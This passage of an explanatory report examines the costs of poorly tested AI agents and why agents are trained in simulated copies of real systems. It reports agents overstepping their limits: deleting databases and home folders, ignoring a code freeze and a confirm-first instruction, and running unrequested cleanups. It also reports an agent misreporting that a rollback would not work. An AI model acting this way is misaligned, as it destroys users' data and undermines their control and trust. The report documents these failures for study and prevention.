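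Another AI model judged the results. On average, the agents showed an intention to take the undesirable action in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of such intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%. Two small models rarely completed the harmful actions, mainly because they weren't capable enough.

In the university's press release, *Blind Ambition*, Danelski (2026) describes the second figure as how often the agents "caused damage". All of the damage happened inside simulated computers. More importantly, the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so 80% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

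The impossible tasks are the most relevant to spending. When agents couldn't create the 20,000-gigabyte partition through the menus, they tried low-level disk commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start. One agent noted that the request was unsafe and unrealistic, then continued because the user had asked for it. The DN42 agent similarly failed to check whether its task was possible when it planned to scan more addresses than anyone could ever reach.

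Instructions helped but did not solve the problem. One version told the agents to consider safety and feasibility, and a second also told them to pause and reflect before every step. With the second version, the rate of undesirable intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Other models improved less. Some agents correctly described the danger but went ahead anyway.

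Shayegani and colleagues ended every run after 15 steps, so their study can't show how long an agent would have kept going. The more recent *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which used human annotations to judge agents' progress during a task, found that Claude Opus 5 Max got stuck on several parts of its tasks, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions. Newer models may recognise impossible requests more often, but a strong one can still fail to notice that it is making no progress.

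### Self-restraint or an outside limit?

The best argument for self-monitoring is that a hard cap has to be high. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a single cap that let 99% of the coding sessions finish would be nearly 300 times the cost of the median session. An ordinary session could waste a lot of money without reaching that cap, and an agent that recognised a hopeless task could save much of it.

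The argument for an outside limit is that an agent's judgement is most likely to fail when the operator needs it most. An agent that keeps retrying because it expects the next attempt to work will also predict that it can finish within the budget. Suppose 300 of an operator's 1,000 runs fail, at $10 each. If early stopping halves that $3,000 cost, the operator saves $1,500, but one undetected loop over a weekend could cost more. Lin and colleagues measured average savings, which are weak evidence about such rare cases.

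Some spending also continues regardless of what the model decides. Software may keep restarting the model, as in the Relux Works case, or rented machines may stay on after the agent abandons its task.

The two approaches work well together, because self-monitoring lowers the usual bill and a limit enforced from outside caps the largest possible one. Software around the model can also do some of the planning. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layer that predicts whether further paid tool calls will help the agent reach its goal and keeps its spending within a budget, without retraining the model.

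For agents that run on its own platform, Anthropic offers both the countdown and an enforced spending cap that pauses the session. Avilla (2026) explains in *Budgets*, a guide to the cap, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost". The cap tracks the cost of tokens, so rented machines still need a separate limit.

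## What other damage do poorly tested agents do, and who pays?

Poorly tested agents delete data, interrupt services, send money to the wrong people and waste strangers' time. The owner of the account the agent was using usually bears the loss, unless a vendor chooses to give a refund. Spending limits do little to prevent this damage, because a command that deletes a database costs almost nothing to run.

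How serious the harm is depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A backup can restore a database, and an outage ends when the service returns. But a cryptocurrency payment is final unless the recipient sends it back, and strangers can't recover the hours they spend dealing with someone else's agent.

### Deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds and runs software from written requests. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in production was supposed to change. The agent had write access to the live database and deleted it anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work, but Lemkin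 recovered the data himself.

Many retellings repeat the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. Models generate such explanations afterward, when asked, and this one deserves no more trust than the agent's statement about the rollback, which was wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent working in development, where programmers build software before releasing it, should never have been able to delete production data. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SFist (2025) reported that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that he said Replit had backups.

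A person watching the agent may be too slow to help. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes how an agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, while the founder was monitoring the agent. Other accounts say that the agent was supposed to work only on a test copy of the system but found a key that also gave access to the live system, and that the deletion also erased the backups.

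### The Codex deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on 9 July 2026. The best-known deletion happened the next day, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026). A Codex sub-agent was doing a cleanup task on the Mac of Matt Shumer, an AI investor, when it got the location of a folder wrong and ran a command that deletes files without moving them to the Trash. By the time Shumer stopped it, most of his home folder was gone.

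Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes similar complaints from two developers, Joey Kudish and Bruno Lemos. Kudish said that Codex finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home folder. Lemos lost the contents of a live database. According to 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, he had asked only for test data to try out his app on his own computer, but the agent also ran tests that clear database tables. Kudish had backups, and Lemos had made one by hand an hour earlier.

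Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, confirmed "a handful" of such reports. His explanation appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Programs find a user's home folder through a variable called HOME. The model tried to set HOME to a temporary folder but then deleted the real home folder by mistake, presumably because the change hadn't taken effect when the deletion command read the variable. Sottiaux said this was more likely when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of risky actions.

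This explains Shumer's loss and perhaps Kudish's. It doesn't explain Lemos's, since the agent there cleared a database by running the wrong tests.

On 16 July, OpenAI widened Codex's check for forced deletion commands, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a brief second-hand summary, lists the later measures: an instruction not to reuse variables such as HOME for temporary folders, stricter checks on risky deletions, and further reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. Vaughan points out that a list of forbidden commands can't cover every way of writing a deletion. A sandbox can stop any deletion outside the project folder, however it is written, because it blocks all changes there.

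OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the model to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find them, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files.

OpenAI also estimated how often the model took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Vaughan gives the rates as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and concludes that a heavy user will almost inevitably suffer a destructive action within a working week. That overstates the risk. OpenAI's category also includes disabling monitoring and uploading private data, and OpenAI scored whole turns (everything the agent does in response to one message), not single commands. If every turn carries the same independent risk,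 the chance of at least one such action in n turns is

1 − (1 − 0.00019)^n

Someone who sends the agent 50 messages a day would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of these actions in a five-day week. A thousand such users would see about 48 of them a week. The problem can therefore be rare for each customer and still reach the news within days of a release. OpenAI based its estimates on its own staff's use and warns that they don't directly measure the risk to customers.

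### After the repairs

Vaughan writes that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval settings in place. That fits the July cases. But Vaughan also cites an April report in which the automatic reviewer, itself an AI model, approved the deletion of an entire project because the agent had wrongly judged a rewrite to be complete.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the contents of a friend's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used Codex on a Mac. Codex had permission to write only to its own subfolder, and its log contained no command to delete or move the missing files. Either the app removed them in a way the log didn't record, or something else on the computer did.

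The most expensive complaint came in November, when a user called lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex had wrecked a server after a request to restart it, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one customer's claim and one of the least supported complaints. The model was GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than in the July cases. OpenAI has reported that a related model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests.

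Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also caused damage. Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. According to Claude's diagnosis, quoted in Willison (2025), the command listed three project folders for deletion, followed by the symbol for the user's home folder.

Another approach is to make deletions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and saves intermediate versions so the agent can correct itself. Agents corrected the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary file system and interrupted the user less. Such a file system could have saved Shumer's files but not Lemos's database, which a file system on his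 own computer doesn't control.

### Outages

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. A Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

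Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions in AWS). It did not deny that an AI tool was involved, but called this "a coincidence". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since begun requiring a second person's review for access to production.

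A senior employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the other incident didn't affect any customer-facing AWS service. The newspaper's follow-up, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents at the company.

Neither side has published the internal review, so the only public evidence is accounts from anonymous employees and from a company defending its product. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about which one was the cause.

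### Money sent away

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and the goal of turning it into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers soon created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts of these tokens to people who asked for help.

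One user asked for 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent all the tokens it held, about 53 million.

Pash later explained how this happened. The agent's software had crashed because a tool's name was too long. After a restart, the agent still had its notes on disk but had lost the conversation that mentioned its existing tokens. It bought a small amount for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

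SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000 and ForkLog at about $250,000, but the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. Market prices apply to small trades, and suddenly selling 5% of all the tokens in existence pushes the price down. The agent couldn't have sold them for $441,000 that day either, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the loss.

The tokens had also cost Pash nothing. The story drew so much trading that fees brought the agent's wallet back above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The transfer is public, but Pash is the only source for the explanation.

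### Costs to outsiders

Some tests harm people who never agreed to them. The DN42 volunteers spent a day dealing with an agent whose planned scan could have knocked many of them off the network. PocketOS's customers depended on a database they had no way to protect. Even a test that its operator meant to isolate can harm an outside company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

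None of this damage appears on the operator's bill, so a spending cap can't limit it. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 unwanted emails and each recipient takes 30 seconds to read and delete one. That wastes about 83 hours of other people's time and might cost the operator a few dollars. The operator can limit the harm by restricting how many people the agent may contact and how quickly.

The operator gets the benefit of skipping a trial while other people bear part of the risk, so it will test too little even if it calculates its own costs carefully.

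### Was it the agent or the permissions?

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage comes up in some form after most incidents. To examine it, one can ask whether a person or an ordinary script with the same access would have done the same, and whether a trial on a copy of the system would have exposed the fault.

Some deletions attributed to agents are really faults in ordinary scripts, which would do the same damage whoever wrote them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that Codex wrote to remove a Reddit user's temporary folders. A misplaced backslash caused the script to wipe the drive. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* describes a Codex-written cleanup script that deleted all but 34 kilobytes of a developer's 3 terabytes in cloud storage, though the developer later recovered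 the data.

ICAEW reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to check with her before acting on her email. It started deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her instruction.

| Case | Would a person or script with the same access have done it? | Would a trial on a copy have exposed it? |
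|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Unlikely for a person told to change nothing | Probably, if it included a freeze and empty query results |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Possible, but a second engineer would normally have checked the change | Probably, since the deletion was part of the agent's plan |
| Shumer's files | A script with the same error would have | Only after many runs, because the error was rare |
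| Lemos's database | Yes, developers sometimes run tests on the wrong database | Yes, if the trial included the follow-up tests |
| Lobstar Wilde's tokens | Not a script that sent a fixed amount | Only if it included a crash and an existing balance |
| Yue's inbox | Not a script that always asked for confirmation | Only with a full-sized inbox |
| Backslash script | Yes | Yes, on the first run |

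These answers are judgements from public accounts, but they suggest that Amazon's argument is only partly right. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but we can't tell whether an engineer would have chosen to without comparing how often engineers and agents make such mistakes with equal access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

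Amazon's new mandatory second review is weak evidence about whether user error was the cause, because it would be a sensible response either way. The Decoder argues, however, that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. The AI tools' permissions are more telling. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated the tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. That access is reasonable for engineers because they are expected to judge when to use it, and an AI tool may not have the same judgement.

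Trials can also miss rare failures. At the rate Vaughan gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, an operator would need about 15,800 turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious unauthorised action. Few customers will run that many, so restricting the agent's permissions is still necessary after a clean trial.

### Refunds and contracts

Under AWS's customer agreement, customers are responsible for activity under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. An agent uses the customer's credentials, so its mistakes count as the customer's activity. Vendors often forgive part of a bill, as AWS did for the DN42 operator and Google did for the overnight training job, but they are not obliged to.

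Publicity may help a customer get support. Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views, and Ticong reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted Shumer to offer help. An unknown customer with the same problem might get only a standard reply.

Under their standard terms, software vendors typically owe no more for any failure than the customer paid in fees over the previous year, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even after losing years of files. Large companies can negotiate higher limits, but individuals and small firms usually accept the terms as written.

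*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses the money on an unauthorised bet. Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to repay the user. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned its members about agents that act beyond what a user intended.

### Courts

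Customers of a company that uses an agent have a better claim, because their contract is with that company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned bad advice and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its agent for a deleted booking.

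Outsiders have no contract with the operator, so they would generally have to prove that the operator was careless and that this caused their loss. A failure to test the agent could help prove carelessness, but many courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial harm. A volunteer who lost an afternoon also has little reason to sue.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets individuals claim compensation for data that a defective product destroys or corrupts. Vendors can't exclude this liability in their terms. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it could cover a family's photographs but not a developer's production database. A claimant would still have to show that the software was defective, and a vendor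 could argue that the user had turned off its safeguards.

### Insurance

A company can't assume that its existing insurance covers an agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has offered optional general liability wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI. Specialist cover is available from firms such as Armilla, which began selling insurance against AI errors in 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

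Lichtenberg describes a proposal called the Agentic Risk Standard, from researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies. For ordinary work such as writing a report, a neutral account would hold the agent's fee until someone had verified the result. For tasks that involve a customer's money, the agent's provider would also have to put up collateral, and an underwriter could promise to repay losses in exchange for a premium.

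The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the main obstacle. If an agent loses a customer's $10,000 once in every 1,000 tasks, the underwriter has to charge at least $10 a task to break even. If it happens once in every 100, the minimum is $100. Operators rarely know their agents' failure rate that precisely, and a new model can change it suddenly.

A single fault in a model could also lead to insurance claims from many customers at once, because thousands of them may switch to the same model in the same week, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. House fires in different cities, by contrast, are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be in a year.

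## Why are agents trained and tested in copies of real systems?

Developers build copies of real systems mainly because training an agent takes a huge number of attempts, many from identical starting conditions, and a live website or company database can't supply them. Copies also keep an agent's mistakes away from real data and money, but surprise bills have had little to do with why the copies exist.

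### The parts of an environment

A training environment needs a starting state, tools, a task, and a way to score the result and reset everything. The table compares two common kinds. The repository example comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

| Part | Copied online shop | Code repository |
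|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A database of products, customers and past orders | The code as it stood on a certain date, with a known bug |
| Tools | Search, open a product page, fill a basket, pay | Read and edit files, run commands |
| Task | Buy something that meets certain conditions | Fix the bug |
| Scoring | Compare the database before and after | Run the tests that the bug caused to fail |
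| Reset | Restore the original database | Delete the copy and start a new one |

One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has only one, because setting up another repository takes fairly little work.

AI models can now write environments too. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to produce 1,000 of them, covering areas such as shopping, travel and finance. On average, each has 35 tools, a database of about 18 tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

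### One episode in a copied shop

Suppose the task is to buy two packs of coffee filters that fit the machine in the customer's last order, for less than $15 including delivery. The environment loads its database and gives the agent the task and a list of tools.

The agent opens the order history and finds a machine that takes size 4 filters. It searches for that size and gets two results, at $6 and $9 a pack. It puts two of the $6 packs in the basket, but $4 delivery brings the total to $16. The agent then switches to free collection, pays $12 and reports that it has finished, which ends the episode. The card number is fictional, and no warehouse receives the order.

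The scoring program now compares the database with its original state and looks for one new order with the right product, the right quantity and a total under $15. It should also check that nothing else has changed. Otherwise, an agent that also cancelled the customer's previous order would still get full marks. The environment then restores the database for the next attempt.

Wang and colleagues give 1 point for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt and scores −1. Code collects evidence from the database, and an AI judge decides the score using that evidence and the record of the attempt. In their tests, agents trained this way generally did better than agents trained with scores from code alone or the judge alone, partly because rigid code sometimes scored an attempt wrongly when the environment had a fault.

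Such faults can teach a model the wrong lesson. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. When the program that displayed the pictures timed out, the model got a zero, as if it had painted badly. The developer fixed this by leaving those attempts out of training.

### How scores change the model

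Wang and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which has the model try the same task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets an adjusted score of

(score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

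If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task because there is no difference to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time. A model still needs many attempts to learn from tasks this hard. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

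### Why not train on the real system?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each and goes through the whole set 50 times. That comes to

1,000 × 16 × 50 = 800,000 episodes

If one episode in 10,000 does $5,000 of damage, 800,000 training episodes on a live system would cause 80 incidents and cost $400,000, before counting any harm to outsiders. These numbers are illustrative but not extreme. Wang and colleagues trained one small model for up to 96 steps with 1,024 episodes per step, or about 98,000 episodes in total. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a finished product, took actions its users would strongly object to in about one of every 5,000 turns, roughly twice the damage rate per episode assumed here. Many of those actions would cost far less than $5,000, but a model early in training would presumably make more mistakes than a finished one.

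Still, computing may cost more than the $400,000 in damage. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that an episode will soon use about 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. At that price, 800,000 episodes would cost $6 million in computing, and the damage would add only about 7%. A developer that ignored harm to other people might be willing to pay the extra 7%.

The lack of a reset would be harder to get around. If an agent buys the last pack of filters on the first attempt, the second attempt starts with none in stock, and comparing the two scores no longer means much. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that some actions on a real website, such as deleting an item, can't be undone.

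Copies also make training faster because many can run at once. At five minutes each, 800,000 episodes would take 7.6 years to run one after another, but less than three days across 1,024 copies. A real shop has only one stock of filters and one set of customer accounts, so simultaneous attempts would interfere with each other.

Most online shops wouldn't let developers train agents on their real sites. Div Garg, whose company AGI built copies of Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, told *The New York Times* that training means running thousands of agents at the same time. "If you do that on a real website, you will get blocked," he said (republished by The Star as *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, 2025).

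Copying a site also creates a legal problem. United Airlines sent Garg's company a takedown notice over a near-perfect copy of its website, so he removed the logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the newspaper that such copies could infringe copyright but that courts might eventually allow them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Testing also takes more attempts than most people expect. Let p be the chance that an agent does serious damage in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set this chance to 5%:

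(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

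If the true rate of serious incidents were exactly 1 in 10,000 trials, 30,000 trials on a live system would cause about three. If those incidents happened in a copy, the tester could reset it after each one. The tester could also change the agent's instructions and rerun the same tasks from the same starting states, which is impossible on a live system whose state has since changed.

Even in a copy, the model's tokens cost money. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost $9.70 on average, and at that rate 30,000 trials would cost $291,000. At the median cost of 61 cents, they would cost about $18,000. A large developer can afford either amount, but a small company trying out an agent probably can't. These estimates also depend on the trials resembling the agent's real work, which isn't guaranteed in a copy.

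### Do environments exist because of runaway bills?

Training environments are older than the agents that have run up large bills. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a free collection that included Atari games, Go on a small board and simulated robots. An agent that failed at one of these tasks had no way to spend anyone's money.

Gym was built to let researchers compare their methods on the same problems. Each environment had a version number that went up whenever its behaviour changed, so that nobody would compare scores from different versions. Gym also popularised a simple way to connect an agent to an environment. A "reset" command starts an episode and returns the first observation. A "step" command carries out one action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal of whether the episode is over. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the updated version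 of Gym that researchers now use. Environments for language models still use much the same commands.

Concern about damage also goes back at least to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the problem of "safe exploration". An agent has to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, and some of these may be disastrous, such as flying a robot helicopter into the ground. The paper suggests doing more of the exploring in simulation, but says some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. In those cases, it suggests letting the agent act freely only where people can reverse or limit the worst it could do. A separate cloud account with a small hard cap applies the same idea to spending.

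Building a copy of every tool takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, a testing system from 2023, avoided this by having a language model imitate the tools. When an agent called a banking tool, the model made up a plausible reply. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) later ran a range of agents on ToolEmu's test cases, and an AI judge found risky actions in 524 of the 934 runs (56%). The cases were meant to expose risky behaviour, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents take risks in ordinary use. Because the tools were imitated, testers could look for that behaviour without endangering anyone.

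Companies that build environments today mostly talk about making agents more capable. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* treats environments as part of "the data problem", since a model needs far more practice than recordings of people can supply. Wang and colleagues say that training on real systems is too expensive because it takes thousands of stable, efficient interactions with services that often have no public interface for software. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* also mentions safety, explaining that Amazon uses simulated versions of old computer systems to bring out failures "safely and repeatedly".

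None of these explanations involves surprise bills. An employee at one environment company told Barber and Denain that customers request training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as benchmark environments. So an agent may have spent millions of episodes in copies of office and shop systems without anyone checking what it does with a cloud account. An operator worried about bills has good reason to test an agent in an environment, but will probably have to add a spending test.

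### What environments cost

AI labs build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. These prices are rough, since the interviewees were anonymous and several sell environments.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
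| One task with its scoring | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use by one lab | 4–5 times the ordinary price |
| 100 environments written by GPT-5 (Wang and colleagues) | $57 in model fees |

In the earlier example, even the $300,000 copy would cost less than the $400,000 of damage. But at $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,000 tasks would add $200,000 to $2 million. The developer would need tasks and scoring on the live system too, so it's unclear how much of that expense to count as part of the copy's cost.

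Mechanize, which sells environments, argues that buying cheap tasks wastes more money than it saves. With 64 attempts at $7.50 each, a task uses $480 of computing in one training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A lab that bought a faulty task for $200 would waste that computing. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a lab running its own model may pay less than the $15 per million tokens assumed here, but the argument also applies at half the price.

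Training in the environments that GPT-5 wrote helped despite their bugs. AI judges found bugs in 74% or 83% of a sample, depending on the judge, and judged that bugs made 12–14% of the tasks impossible to complete. Wang and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in about half of the environments, and its success rate on a collection of real tools it hadn't trained with rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. Variety seems to have mattered a great deal, because another small model got much worse after training in only ten environments but improved steadily with 100 and then 526.

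Investors expect the market for training environments to grow. Bespoke Labs has raised $40 million, and its backers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato, a start-up that copies websites, raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and even that sum would be small next to the roughly $19 billion that they say OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

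Meta and Hugging Face also launched a free collection of environments, OpenEnv, in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) defines an environment as everything an agent needs for a task, including its tools and credentials, "and nothing else". Developers can use the same environment for training and real work, so an agent could practise with exactly the permissions it will have later.

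In Calendar Gym, one of these environments, agents succeeded at about 90% of scheduling tasks when the request gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary words, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts OpenEnv. A company that had tested only with identifiers would not have found this problem until real users ran into it.

### Training inside a model's predictions

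Some developers now use ToolEmu's earlier idea to train agents. A second model reads the agent's action and predicts what the shop would have displayed, so the developers don't have to run a copy of the shop.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a system of this kind called DreamGym. They trained a small model on records of agents using websites and other systems. Each time the agent acts, the model receives the task, the history of the episode and several similar past cases, then reasons about what would happen next and writes the result. It also generates new tasks by varying those the agent solves about half the time, which are the most useful for training because successes and failures are evenly balanced.

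The table gives success rates for one agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, on tests of online shopping, household tasks and general web use.

| Where the agent trained | Interactions with the original environment | Shopping | Household | Web use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

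Agents trained only in DreamGym did almost as well as ordinarily trained agents on two tests and better on the third. Training them briefly in the original environment afterwards gave the best results, with a sixteenth of the interactions. On the web test, DreamGym also cut training effort, including computing time, to between a fifth and a third of the usual amount.

"Zero interactions" is a slight overstatement, because the predicting model had learned from thousands of recorded interactions. The paper's text also claims success rates above 30% on web use, but its own results range from 9% to 15%. More importantly, all three original environments were already simulations or copies. The experiment therefore shows that a predicted copy can replace a working copy, not that it can replace a live system.

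*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, compares an agent trained with a real search engine to one trained in fictional worlds, where a model invented every search result. On a test that required gathering facts from the real web, the agent trained in fictional worlds scored 50.3%, and the one trained with the real search engine scored 45.6%. The same model scored 34% before training.

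The fictional search results deliberately left out part of the answer, so the agent had to open the full pages. During training, it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4. The agent with the real search engine went down to 1.5, because the short summaries in the results often seemed to be enough. An agent can therefore learn a better habit in an environment that is harder than the real one in the right way. That habit may also cost more, since every extra page adds text to the context.

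Training on predicted replies doesn't always help. In another of the team's experiments, training in an ordinary simulation slightly lowered the success rate on one test of tool use, from 32.4% to 31.5%. Training raised it to 36.1% when the simulator received detailed instructions about the hidden state of the system and which errors to produce. Wang and colleagues got better results from coded environments than from having GPT-5 imitate the same tools. A database records that the agent has bought the last pack of filters, but a model predicting the shop's replies may fail to account for the purchase. Each predicted reply also requires another call to a model, so the method isn't necessarily cheap. The Qwen team describes its simulator as "Not for Cost Reduction" and values it for situations that are rare or too risky to produce in a real system.

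### Putting a bill into the test

A developer can test an agent's spending by giving the environment a simulated cloud account. When the agent starts a machine, the environment records an hourly price and a start time. No real machine runs, but the account accumulates charges according to a simulated clock.

The fake bill should update as slowly as a real one. If it updates every eight hours, an agent that checks after ten minutes will see a balance of zero, and testers can see whether it treats that as permission to continue. The simulated clock should also keep running after the agent says it has finished. If testers move it forward by 60 hours, the bill will include charges for any machine the agent left on over the weekend. An ordinary test would miss this mistake because it ends when the task does.

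The environment can also produce errors that are known to cause overspending, such as a request that times out even though it started a machine. A careful agent would list the machines in the account before repeating the request. The Qwen team's simulator already produces similar problems when instructed to. In one example, it simulates a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so a large software package downloads normally but fails to install.

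The score then has to fall as the simulated cost rises. A simple version is

score = S − w × (cost / budget)

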